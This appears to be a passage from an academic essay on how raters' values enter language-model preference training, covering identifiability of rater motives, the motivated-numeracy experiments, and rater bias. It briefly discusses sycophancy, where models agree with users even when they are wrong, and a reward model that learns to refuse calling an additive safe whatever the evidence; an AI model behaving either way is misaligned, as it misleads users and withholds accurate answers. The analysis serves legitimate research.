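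In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), for example, researchers extracted values from existing preference datasets and trained models on them. Training on positive values made the models refuse unsafe requests more often, while negative values had the opposite effect. Training on open-mindedness or justice made their responses more empathetic and validating. Although the values changed the models' behaviour, question-answering tests gave no sign that their factual answers had become worse.

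The product view is not enough here because Nyrup's definition applies equally to a model that requires strong evidence before calling a chemical safe and to a model that never calls it safe. Douglas's distinction between direct and indirect roles is meant to separate these two cases.

### From classifiers to language models

Most philosophical work on values in machine learning concerns classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that values are unavoidable in their design. Data never single out one conclusion, so a program needs assumptions that go beyond the data. Engineers may choose assumptions for their simplicity, for example, but justifying simplicity over other standards eventually involves appealing to social aims. Engineers must also decide how much error to tolerate. A program that detects people can be 70 per cent accurate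 if it switches on office lights, but it should be close to perfect if it stops a car from hitting pedestrians.

Sterkenburg thinks the step from assumptions to social aims is too quick, since engineers can choose an assumption because it fits the subject. The designers of the digit reader built in the knowledge that a shape stays the same when it moves slightly across the image. Practical concerns, such as how much computation it needed, also influenced the design, so Sterkenburg agrees that it was not value-free.

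The argument about error also applies to preference training, but the threshold is much harder to find. Nyrup notes that designers of a classifier can weight false positives and false negatives differently. Nobody sets such weights for the claim that minimum wages reduce employment. The balance between the two kinds of error results from many choices by raters whose thresholds differ.

Errors are also harder to find, because many contested empirical claims have no record to check an answer against. Johnson's main case is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and its scores can be checked against rearrests. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with rearrests over two years and found that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

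Defenders of COMPAS can say that it only reports a risk and leaves the decision to the judge. In response, Johnson cites Rudner's point that a probability can also be wrong, and evidence that the scores sway judges. A language model could likewise say "probably" and leave the decision to the user. But raters choose between hedged and confident answers, so their preferences also influence how much the model hedges.

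The biggest difference concerns the data. Johnson takes it as obvious that training data carry social patterns, and sets this aside to ask whether an algorithm could be value-free even in principle. Sterkenburg also sets the data aside. In preference training the ratings are the data, so we most need to understand what both of them set aside. This difference also weakens the comparison with the digit reader, because a program that predicts correct labels well is reading digits well, while a reward model that predicts raters well may still be wrong about the world.

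### Proper caution, improper result

Attribution would matter less if training passed raters' reasons to the model intact. Suppose users ask whether a new food additive is safe for infants, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.8 that it is. A rater thinks that wrongly reassuring parents is 19 times as bad as needlessly worrying them, so she requires a probability of at least 0.95 before calling the additive safe. She prefers an answer saying that nobody has yet shown it to be safe, and the other raters agree with her. Her values play the indirect role that Douglas allows.

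In every comparison used to train the reward model, the raters rejected the answer "it is safe." Their rule was to reject it while the probability that the additive is safe was below 0.95, but a simpler rule, to reject it always, fits the same ratings equally well. If training settles on the simpler rule, a parent who later pastes in enough large new trials to raise the probability to 0.99 may still be told that nobody has shown the additive to be safe, even though the raters would have changed their answer. Programs do pick up such shortcuts. Nyrup mentions one for classifying skin lesions, which learned that the malignant ones in its training photographs were more likely to be next to a ruler.

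Nobody in the example used values in the direct role. The rater set a high threshold, the developer wanted careful answers, and the reward model predicted the ratings correctly. The language model still behaves as if someone had decided in advance that the additive is unsafe. Conversely, ratings from people with opposite convictions might cancel out, producing a model that follows the evidence even though none of its raters did.

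So the view that the model merely transmits raters' reasoning is wrong, or at least unreliable. We can ask raters and developers for their reasons, but we cannot learn from those reasons whether the model's claims respond to evidence. The developer in this example could make the model less likely to learn the simpler rule by showing raters the same claim twice, once with weak evidence and once with strong evidence. Cautious raters would then reward "it is safe" when the evidence is strong, and a rule that always rejects it would no longer fit their choices.

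## Can a rating show whether a rater set a high bar or followed a conviction?

A developer would also learn something about the raters by showing them the same claim with weak and with strong evidence. The developer can learn very little from a single rating, because people can make the same choice for quite different reasons.

### Four raters and one claim

In a hypothetical case, a user asks whether a recent rise in the minimum wage reduced employment in a region. One answer says it did, and the other says the evidence doesn't settle the question. The answers are equally clear and polite, and every rater has seen the same studies. Given those studies, the probability that the rise reduced employment is $p$.

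The *cautious rater* thinks that asserting a false claim is four times as bad as withholding a true one, so the two errors cost 4 and 1. By the threshold formula, she prefers the assertion only when $p$ is above 0.8. Put another way, the advantage of asserting over withholding is

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4,$$

and she chooses the assertion when this is positive.

The *committed rater* supports minimum wages and rejects the claim on principle, whatever the studies found. If $p$ is 0.6, he and the cautious rater give identical ratings. If $p$ is 0.95, the cautious rater switches to favoring the assertion, while the committed rater still rejects it.

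The *sympathetic rater* dislikes minimum wages. She worries about errors as much as the cautious rater does, but she also adds a bonus, $k$, to the conclusion she likes. She prefers the assertion when $5p - 4 + k$ is positive. A bonus of 2 lowers her threshold from 0.8 to 0.4, and with a bonus above 4 she prefers the assertion even if it is certainly false.

The *mistaken rater* applies the right threshold, 0.8, and gives neither conclusion a bonus. But he misreads the studies and overestimates the odds of the claim by a factor of six. When the evidence supports a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3, he sees odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. So he chooses the assertion whenever $p$ is above 0.4.

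| Rater | Evidence supports 0.3 | Evidence supports 0.6 | Evidence supports 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Withhold | Withhold | Assert |
| Committed | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| Sympathetic (bonus of 2) | Withhold | Assert | Assert |
| Mistaken | Withhold | Assert | Assert |

No single column distinguishes all four raters. The three columns together identify the committed rater, except that someone with a threshold of 0.99 would give the same three ratings, a caveat Douglas accepted about unmoved reasoners. The columns don't distinguish the sympathetic rater from the mistaken one. Both switch at 0.4, so collecting ratings at more levels of evidence would not help.

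### A moderate bonus is a shifted threshold

With a bonus of 2, the sympathetic rater's advantage from asserting is $5p - 2$. Now consider somebody with no bonus who thinks that missing a true claim is a little worse than asserting a false one, so that the errors cost 3 and 2. The advantage for this person is

$$3p - 2(1-p) = 5p - 2.$$

The two expressions are the same, so at every level of evidence these raters agree on which answer is better and by how much. The random variation that the Bradley-Terry formula allows for would not distinguish them either, because both would pick the assertion equally often.

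A rater with error penalties $a$ and $b$ and a bonus of $k$ behaves exactly like a rater with penalties $a-k$ and $b+k$ and no bonus. As long as both new penalties are positive, a conviction can't be distinguished from an ordinary opinion about which mistake is worse. It can be detected only when it is strong enough to make one of the penalties negative, which would mean that the rater welcomes an error. Mild convictions, which are probably more common, go undetected.

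Economists who study discrimination have the same problem. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) models an employer who gains from a worker's productivity but may also have a taste for or against the worker's group. This taste, the value of productivity and the employer's next-best option combine into one hiring threshold. The employer's beliefs about the group, which may be wrong, determine which workers seem to reach it. In the model, any discriminating employer's decisions could also be produced by dislike alone or by beliefs alone.

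Psychologists meet a version of this problem when they ask people whether statements are true. They use signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true from false from how readily they say "true". *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* gives the usual formulas. $H$ is the share of true statements that a person calls true, $F$ is the share of false statements that the person calls true, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

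$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Suppose a person accepts 80 per cent of true statements and 40 per cent of false ones when the statements suit their politics, but 60 per cent of true statements and 20 per cent of false ones when they don't. The person tells true from false equally well in both cases ($d'$ is about 1.1), but their threshold for accepting a statement, $c$, is lower for welcome statements (−0.29) than for unwelcome ones (0.29).

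Real data look fairly similar. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, participants judged statements by politicians, and political agreement had an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief but only about 0.08 on discernment. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* likewise found that news headlines that fit people's ideology shifted the threshold but had no credible effect on discrimination.

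A change in $c$ could mean that people use their politics only to decide how much evidence is enough, but $c$ would also change if they liked some statements more or had started out thinking those statements more probable. The method also requires the researcher to know which statements are true, and perhaps nobody knows whether a contested economic claim is true.

### What preference labels can identify

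A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to recover it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) applies this test to models of how people choose. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if a rater's choices follow the usual formula, the frequency of each choice determines the difference in value between any two options. These frequencies do not necessarily determine what gave the options their value. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited.

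These results assume that we know how the rater chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a possibly biased way of pursuing it, and prove that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable bias. Someone who always rejects the minimum-wage claim could be reasoning well in pursuit of a political aim, or reasoning terribly while caring only about truth.

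Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not settle this either. If we can explain a person's behaviour by saying that they pursue some goal, we can explain it about as briefly by saying that they have the opposite goal and always choose what serves it worst. Another simple description gives the person no goals and merely lists what they do. We are right to dismiss such descriptions as absurd, but we do so because of assumptions about people that we could not have learned from watching their choices.

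The theorem covers every conceivable way of reasoning, so it does not rule out understanding raters. But it does mean that more data of the same kind won't solve the problem. In economics, observed choices also fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so Manski (2004) proposed in *Measuring Expectations* that researchers ask people for probabilities instead of assuming what they expect.

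### When the evidence barely varies

As in the food additive example, ratings from properly cautious people can teach a model to reject a conclusion outright. We can put numbers on this using the minimum-wage case. Suppose every rater assigns a loss of 4 to asserting something false and 1 to failing to assert something true, and the evidence for every question in the training data supports a probability of about 0.6. The advantage of asserting is then $5(0.6) - 4 = -1$. If this is the difference in reward, then under the Bradley-Terry formula raters will choose the assertion 27 per cent of the time.

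One reward model might learn the raters' actual rule, $5p - 4$, and another might learn to deduct one point whenever an answer draws this conclusion. Both fit the data, because both predict 27 per cent. If a user later supplies evidence that supports a probability of 0.95, the first model gives the assertion a lead of 0.75, or a 68 per cent chance of winning. The second still penalises the conclusion itself, as the committed rater does, so the chance stays at 27 per cent.

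Collecting more ratings would only measure the 27 per cent more precisely. The same figure could also come from a divided group in which 73 of every 100 raters always reject the claim and 27 always accept it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that averaging removes influences that push in different directions but not an influence that persistently pushes one way, even if the raters work independently. They are discussing stress among raters, whose effect they present as an untested hypothesis, but the same reasoning applies to a conviction that most raters share.

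Developers often rely on the reward model to infer what raters cared about. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), instructions for collecting preferences tend not to specify the criteria fully, especially when the raters are experts. This is reasonable if the developer wants to learn from expert judgement and the evidence varies enough to reveal the experts' standard.

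### What raters would have to record

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets contain the answers and the rater's choice, often the time of the rating, and sometimes a code for the rater. To tell the four raters apart, a developer would need the evidence each rater saw, the probability each gave the claim, and the reason for each choice.

Varying the evidence distinguishes a rater who set a high bar from one who followed a conviction, but only if the dataset records that evidence. Repeating some questions unchanged would also help, because a rating may not reflect any view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a rater who scored the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100, though confusion about the scale might explain this.

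The probability that each rater assigns to the claim distinguishes the mistaken rater from the sympathetic one. If the evidence supports 50 per cent, both choose the assertion, but the mistaken rater says the claim is about 86 per cent probable and the sympathetic rater says 50. It would be best to ask for the probability before the raters see the answers, so that they don't adjust it to justify their choice.

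Bohren and colleagues showed that asking people what they believe can help explain their decisions. They had 589 people answer 50 maths questions and 577 others act as employers, offering these workers wages based on short profiles. The employers offered Indian workers 32.85 cents on average and Americans 30.71, although the Americans had scored slightly higher. When asked, the employers predicted that Americans would do much worse than Indians, and this mistake explained most of the gap. After the employers learned the true averages, they changed their offers accordingly. An analyst who assumed that they had known the scores from the start would have concluded that they disliked Americans. Of the 105 economics papers on discrimination that Bohren and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 7 per cent allowed for mistaken beliefs.

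Bohren and colleagues also show that a researcher can recover an employer's threshold without asking about beliefs, by varying how much information of one kind the employer gets, such as one customer review or five. With more reviews, the employer learns how good the worker is, and a mistaken first impression matters less. This method doesn't work for a claim that is simply true or false. If a rater starts by overestimating the odds sixfold, this affects the rater's choices in the same way as dividing the ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error by six, however many studies the rater sees.

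A stated probability still doesn't show why somebody misread the evidence. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proves for a standard model of belief that whenever someone leans towards a welcome conclusion, an unbiased person with different starting assumptions would reach the same beliefs whatever the evidence. Specially designed experiments can sometimes distinguish the two. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, asked people for an estimate that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. He then showed them a message saying it was too high, or too low, and asked whether the source was truthful. Since they thought either message equally likely to be right, an unbiased person would learn nothing about the source, and any extra trust in the welcome message points to a motive.

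Even then, the sympathetic rater and the person with error costs of 2 and 3 can't be told apart, because both say 50 per cent and both choose the assertion. They differ only in their reasons. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, measured a similar difference. They gave 839 people stories such as one about a man whose friend is under investigation for possessing cocaine. Participants estimated how probable the friend's innocence was on the evidence, and what range of estimates the evidence allowed, both for an impartial observer and for the man himself. They then said what the man ought to believe. Across the stories, 42 per cent allowed the person involved a more optimistic range than the impartial observer, and 17 per cent recommended a belief outside the range they had said the person's evidence allowed.

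The 17 per cent openly put a moral reason in place of evidence. The 42 per cent are harder to interpret, because stretching the range of reasonable estimates is not quite the same as changing a threshold, and 23 per cent also stretched the pessimistic end. These people were also advising fictional characters, whereas a paid rater whose instructions call for accuracy has more reason to hide a conviction, and may not be aware of it.

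A developer could avoid relying on raters' accounts of their motives by setting the probability threshold for assertions itself. If it tells raters that an answer should assert an economic claim only when the claim's probability is above 0.8, a rater who puts the probability at 0.5 and still picks the assertion has not followed the instructions. The developer won't know whether the rater disagreed about how serious an error would be or liked the conclusion, but it can correct the rating either way.

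## Do people judge evidence by their political identity?

A developer can set the threshold for its raters in advance, but each rater still has to judge how strong the evidence is. Psychologists have tested whether political identity distorts that judgement, most famously in an experiment where people read the same numbers under different headings. The experiment appeared to show that people read the numbers correctly more often when the right answer suits their politics, and that this bias is strongest in people who are good with numbers. Later studies have mostly confirmed the first finding but not the second.

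The theory behind the experiment is identity-protective cognition, the proposed tendency to read evidence in ways that fit the beliefs of one's own group. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) explain this tendency by the personal consequences of holding a belief. One voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so the voter loses nothing by being wrong, but may lose friends' trust, or even work, by disagreeing with all of them. The voter therefore has a reason to read the evidence as the group does. Kahan and colleagues think this happens on only a few subjects, because most facts never become signs of group membership. For example, Americans do not divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

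A more popular explanation of political disputes about facts is that the public understands little science and relies on quick intuitions. If so, people who are good with numbers should disagree less. If group loyalty causes the disputes instead, these people should disagree at least as much, because they are better at finding support for the answer they want.

### The motivated numeracy experiment

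In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues surveyed 1,111 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. They measured each person's politics and used word problems to test numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then saw one table from a fictional study and chose which of two conclusions it supported.

One version compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives the numbers:

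| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Two shortcuts wrongly suggest that the ban raised crime. Among cities with a ban, crime rose in more than it fell in (223 against 75), and crime rose in more cities with a ban than without one (223 against 107). Neither shortcut compares the proportion of cities in each group where crime rose. That proportion was 75 per cent with a ban (223 of 298) and 84 per cent without one (107 of 128), so the table favours the ban.

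In a second version, the researchers swapped the two column headings, so the same numbers showed the ban raising crime. Two more versions presented the numbers as a trial of a skin cream, one with the headings "Rash got better" and "Rash got worse" and the other with those headings swapped.

Overall, 59 per cent of people chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. With the skin cream, even the more numerate half of the sample was right only 48 per cent of the time, but the top tenth reached 75 per cent. With the gun ban, the top tenth reached only 57 per cent.

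Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how typical liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans would do. Among people who had solved seven numeracy problems, those partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it suited their politics than if it did not. Among people who had solved three, the gap was 25 points. The 20-point difference between these gaps is the evidence that numeracy makes partisans more polarised. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points.

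The gap was wider because numeracy helped more when the right answer was welcome. In those cases, the more numerate Republicans did 21 points better than the less numerate ones, and the more numerate Democrats did 32 points better. When the right answer was unwelcome, numeracy helped Republicans by only 3 points and Democrats by 11, and the researchers could not distinguish either effect from zero. They concluded that numerate partisans accepted the shortcut's answer when it was welcome, and did the arithmetic and found the mistake only when it was unwelcome.

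### What the new labels isolate

A partisan who dismisses a real study may have spotted a real flaw in it, but relabelling rules this out because every version of the table has the same numbers and needs the same arithmetic. Kahan and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the parties on the skin cream versions, which suggests that neither party is worse at reading tables. Swapping the headings lets the researchers test both parties on an unwelcome result. They assigned the tables at random, so the people who saw a welcome result should resemble those who saw an unwelcome one. A partisan gap must therefore come from what the labels mean to the reader.

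A label such as "crime increased" can threaten a reader's group, but it can also contradict what they already believe about guns. A result that surprised Kahan and colleagues suggests that these prior beliefs matter. Whatever their politics, people were about 26 points more likely to get the answer right when the table showed the ban raising crime. The researchers suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected such a ban to fail. If so, that expectation changed how people read the table, independently of party loyalty. The experiment isolates the effect of the subject matter, which includes more than political identity.

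### Two findings with different records

The claim that people judge evidence more accurately when the right answer suits their politics is separate from the claim that numeracy widens this gap. A study that doesn't find a wider gap among more numerate people may still support the first claim.

The first published challenge, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), gave 76 undergraduates at Brown University nine problems each. After exclusions, the main analysis covered 206 answers from 55 students. Those who saw the problems without any help did about 25 points better when the correct answer was welcome than when it was unwelcome, and the gap was almost the same for more and less numerate students.

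Kahan objected to the phrase "failed to replicate" in a letter to the researchers, which appears in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). He said that the sample was too small and varied too little in ideology and numeracy to test his result. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* page summarises a longer reply by Kahan and Peters, who also say that the study had too little statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists) and report a successful replication of their own. Kahan was right that Ballarini and Sloman's study could not refute the numeracy effect. Detecting a difference between two gaps takes many more people than detecting one gap, and Ballarini and Sloman had already acknowledged that they might have missed such a difference. They also could not compare the two sides, because only 1 per cent of their students called themselves conservative.

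Larger studies followed. In *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020) gave 1,202 Americans six problems each, on subjects including guns, welfare and climate change. People at all levels of numeracy did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and more numerate people did better whether or not it suited theirs. The study is a weaker test of the numeracy effect than its size suggests, because the first shortcut always gave the right answer in these problems, whereas both shortcuts gave the wrong answer in the original table. Numerate people could therefore reach an unwelcome but correct answer without doing the harder arithmetic that Kahan thinks they use selectively.

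Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, committed to their plan before they collected data, which reduced the risk of choosing whichever analysis gave the best result. Other researchers disagree on how to classify the findings. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list the study among those with mixed results, while the philosophers Glüer and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, list it among those that did not find the numeracy effect. The study gives the effect weak support at best.

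Stagnaro and colleagues designed a study to answer Kahan's complaint about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after confirming with one of the original researchers that it was suitable. Participants read a table that used the original study's numbers and concerned gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. They were 9.3 percentage points (plus or minus about 4) more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy made almost no difference to this gap, because it improved accuracy just as much when the answer was unwelcome.

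(The 9.3 points cannot be compared directly with Kahan's 25 and 45, which are estimates for people with fairly strong political leanings. Stagnaro and colleagues averaged over their whole sample.)

The numeracy effect did not appear even on gun control, which its defenders could call the only fair test. There, the less numerate half had a gap of 19 points and the more numerate half a gap of 2, the opposite of what Kahan's theory predicts. That reversal could easily be chance, because only about a fifth of the sample saw the gun table. Stagnaro and colleagues mention that an independent team reproduced the effect in Australia, but they found no numeracy effect in their own study, which is the best test so far.

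Newer work has mostly examined the first finding. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, replaced guns with a question that divides Europeans, whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increases support for Islamic extremism. In their first experiment, 974 people in Britain read the table twice, the second time with an explanation of how to do the calculation. They were more accurate when the answer fitted their ideology, and the explanation reduced this bias only slightly. In a second experiment, putting the percentages in the table reduced the bias substantially. In an earlier study of refugee intake by Lind and others, 69 per cent of people were right when the answer fitted their beliefs and 51 per cent when it did not.

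Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, asked Germans to judge real factual claims about climate and energy or about migration and security. The correct responses suited the left for one set of claims and the right for the other. For instance, it suits the right to reject the false claim that German greenhouse gas emissions are still increasing every year. The researchers measured each person's bias by how much better they did on one set than on the other. In a sample of 1,359, this bias was distinct from education and political knowledge, so ignorance alone could not explain it. Bias on one subject was moderately correlated with bias on the other.

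The first finding has exceptions too. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. They found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, even though the parties argued bitterly about the pandemic. This suggests that a political dispute doesn't always affect how people read data about it. For some tables, accuracy did depend heavily on which conclusion the data supported, much as it had with the gun ban, perhaps because both parties expected the same result.

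### Reasonable doubt about surprising data

Prior beliefs offer a rival explanation for the partisan gap. Under Bayes' rule, a person combines new evidence with what they already thought, so a surprising study should change their mind less than it would if they had no earlier opinion. Baker and colleagues point out that this can produce the pattern in the table experiments even if people have no wish to protect a group. They add that participants may misunderstand the task and, when asked what the table shows, answer with what they believe, all things considered.

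It may be reasonable to doubt a surprising study, but a participant can do the arithmetic without believing the result. Reporting that the study found the opposite of what it found is therefore a mistake.

The objection is weaker if the reader is unsure of their own arithmetic, as most participants should have been. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that gun bans reduce crime, and assumes that a study would find whatever is true. She also knows that she reads tables like this correctly only 70 per cent of the time. This table seems to her to show that the ban raised crime. The chance that it really does is

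$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.37.$$

She should conclude that she has probably misread the table, and answer that crime fell. A man with the same skill and the opposite prior should be 90 per cent sure that the same table shows crime rising. They give different answers even though neither of them wants a particular answer to be true.

If the woman read such tables correctly 95 per cent of the time, her figure would rise to 83 per cent, and she would agree with the man. This explanation therefore fits the finding that printed percentages reduce the bias. It implies that numerate people should be less polarised, unless they hold stronger priors or trust their priors more. The later null results are compatible with this explanation, but the original numeracy effect would be hard to reconcile with it.

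A source's partisanship gives people another good reason to doubt it. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (2025) gives a Bayesian account of how people judge political sources that may be biased. In two studies, the model predicted fairly well how people changed their minds. For example, it correctly predicted that a source is more persuasive when its claim conflicts with its own political leaning. People can therefore treat friendly and hostile sources differently without reasoning badly. This cannot explain gaps in the table experiments, however, because the supposed researchers had no stated politics.

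Glüer and Spectre raise a different objection to the motivated explanation. They accept Kahan's definition of motivated reasoning, but argue that the mechanism he thinks produces the numeracy effect only motivates people to reason and involves no motivated reasoning. For example, 100 numerate supporters of gun control might try the shortcut first and do the full calculation only if they dislike the result. If the table supports the ban, the shortcut suggests that crime rose, so all 100 do the calculation and get the right answer. If the table counts against the ban, the shortcut suggests that crime fell, so none of them check and all 100 are wrong. All the calculations they do are correct, and the bias comes entirely from how they decide when to calculate.

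If Glüer and Spectre are right, the numeracy effect, even if real, would give less support to identity-protective cognition. Surprise could also produce this pattern, since someone who expects a ban to work has good reason to double-check evidence that it failed, whether or not they want to please a group.

### Separating motives from prior beliefs

When Stagnaro and colleagues measured prior beliefs and held them constant, the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. An answer that matched a person's prior belief separately added about 6 points. This is good evidence that beliefs about the topic do not explain the whole gap. But a survey question measures a belief only roughly, and whatever it misses may look like an effect of identity. It is also hard to decide how to count a belief that someone acquired from their group.

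A better method is to randomly vary what a subject means to people's groups, so that prior beliefs about it are the same on average in each condition. The Cultural Cognition Project describes such an experiment on the Zika virus. Americans who read neutral information about the virus did not divide along cultural lines. They did divide when the information linked it to global warming, and the two sides swapped positions when the information linked it to illegal immigration instead. This suggests that group meanings matter apart from prior beliefs. But the researchers measured emotional reactions to the virus, not how accurately people read data about it. A Bayesian could also reply that the different texts gave readers different information.

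Thaler's experiment with messages about people's own estimates comes closest to ruling out priors as the explanation, because participants had no prior reason to trust the more welcome message. To adapt the gun table in the same way, researchers would have to ask each participant what result they expect and then build a table around the answer.

Paying people for correct answers can test whether they mean what they say, since some partisans may choose an answer that flatters their side even though they know it is false. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (2024) reports that in earlier studies of existing headlines and claims, payments consistently reduced partisan disagreement, though by very different amounts. It found that payments had little effect on belief in new misinformation. If a partisan gap disappears when people are paid, some of them had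 probably been giving answers they knew were false or had not bothered to think. If the gap remains, their answers are probably sincere, but payment alone cannot show whether the cause is a motive or a prior belief.

Making the evidence easier to read does not separate the two explanations either. Ballarini and Sloman showed some of their students the competing interpretations of each problem before they answered, and the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers shrank from 25 points to 3 among the more numerate. We would expect this under either explanation, because a clear result is harder for someone with a motive to misread and gives someone relying on a prior less reason to think they misread it.

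The evidence therefore supports the view that politics affects how people read data, at least on some subjects, and their measured beliefs probably do not explain all of the effect. It does not establish how much of the effect comes from motivated reasoning. Most of these participants had little reason to try hard, and a paid rater may take more care.

### Which role identity plays

If the woman who supports gun control reads the table correctly and sees that the ban raised crime, she may still say that she wants more evidence before giving up on a policy that could save lives. Her values then play an indirect role by setting a high threshold of evidence for a conclusion that would be dangerous if it were wrong. She still reports what the study found, so somebody with a lower threshold could use her report.

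If her loyalty makes the same numbers look like weaker evidence, or like evidence for the ban, her values have changed $p$, the probability that she compares with the threshold, rather than the threshold itself. This is the direct role, because the appeal of the conclusion has influenced an estimate that should depend only on the data. Her values play this role even though she is sincere and would be offended by the suggestion that politics had affected her arithmetic. The toxicologist who dislikes the chemical industry and overestimates the odds that any chemical is harmful makes the same mistake.

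A prior belief is different if it rests on earlier evidence. Someone who has read ten good studies in favour of gun bans should doubt an eleventh that finds the opposite, and values play neither a direct nor an indirect role in that doubt. But if the prior came from loyalty, values played a direct role in forming it, and even correct use of Bayes' rule will carry their influence into every later judgement.

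Selective checking is harder to classify, because careful people also check. A person may reasonably check harder when a mistake would do more harm, and a supporter of gun control may think that wrongly blaming the ban would cost lives. That would justify caution about acting on the result, but not accepting a welcome first impression of a table when a minute of arithmetic would show that it is wrong. If she checks only the unwelcome results, her values affect which mistakes she finds, and therefore what she thinks the evidence shows. She can remember every check she made and sincerely believe she was careful, unless she asks whether she would have checked the same numbers with the headings swapped.

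## Do raters reward answers that match their own views?

Participants in the table experiments did not choose between two pieces of writing, as raters do. Studies of rating data show that raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the person who asked the question. Far fewer studies have tested whether raters prefer answers that agree with their own politics, and their results on factual claims are mixed.

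### The rating task

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe raters as paid workers whom AI companies often hire through outside vendors or crowdwork platforms. The press has reported low pay, heavy workloads and insecure contracts across this industry. Most of the evidence of psychological strain, however, comes from people who label violent or abusive material, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers.

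Raters' instructions vary. For HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects votes from ordinary users, who usually compare answers from two different models. For Community Alignment, a dataset for studying differences in values, people in five countries chose the best of four answers.

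The HH-RLHF instruction could lead raters to set their own views aside. If a user writes that minimum wages destroy jobs and asks for help with a speech, a rater who supports minimum wages may still choose the answer that agrees with the user, because the user would choose it. Chatbot Arena voters have no such instruction and, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, may just pick the answer they like.

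Raters may also have little time to check facts. Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023, revised 2025), reports a study in which crowd workers earned $2 for filling in several questionnaires and judging 11 statements, mostly by politicians. The researchers based the payment on the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and the least time they thought the task required, which works out at about 17 minutes. At that pace, and with the questionnaires to fill in, a worker has less than a minute and a half per statement. In an experiment reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave raters no internet access because they wanted to know how well people can judge answers on subjects outside their expertise.

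La Barbera, Maddalena and Soprano found that crowd workers on a higher-quality platform with a better-designed task agreed with expert fact-checkers significantly more than workers in earlier studies did. Some errors that look like political bias may therefore come from poor task design. Outsiders can seldom check whether this happens in preference training because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, the available datasets usually omit how long raters had been working, what breaks they took and what they had rated before.

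### Agreement with the user and agreement with the rater

Much of the research concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users even when they are wrong. If raters reward agreement with the user, a model learns to answer that minimum wages don't eliminate jobs when the user supports them, and that they do when the user opposes them. If raters instead reward answers that match their own views, the model learns to give those views to everyone, including users who don't share them.

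Agreeing with the rater is the same as agreeing with the user when the rater wrote the question, as Chatbot Arena voters generally do. But if the voters hold varied opinions, their votes share a preference for agreement with the user. A model trained on those votes would learn to flatter users of all persuasions rather than take a side.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always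 the best, and truthful answers also had an advantage. No feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Since GPT-4 saw only the conversations, the analysis cannot show what the raters believed.

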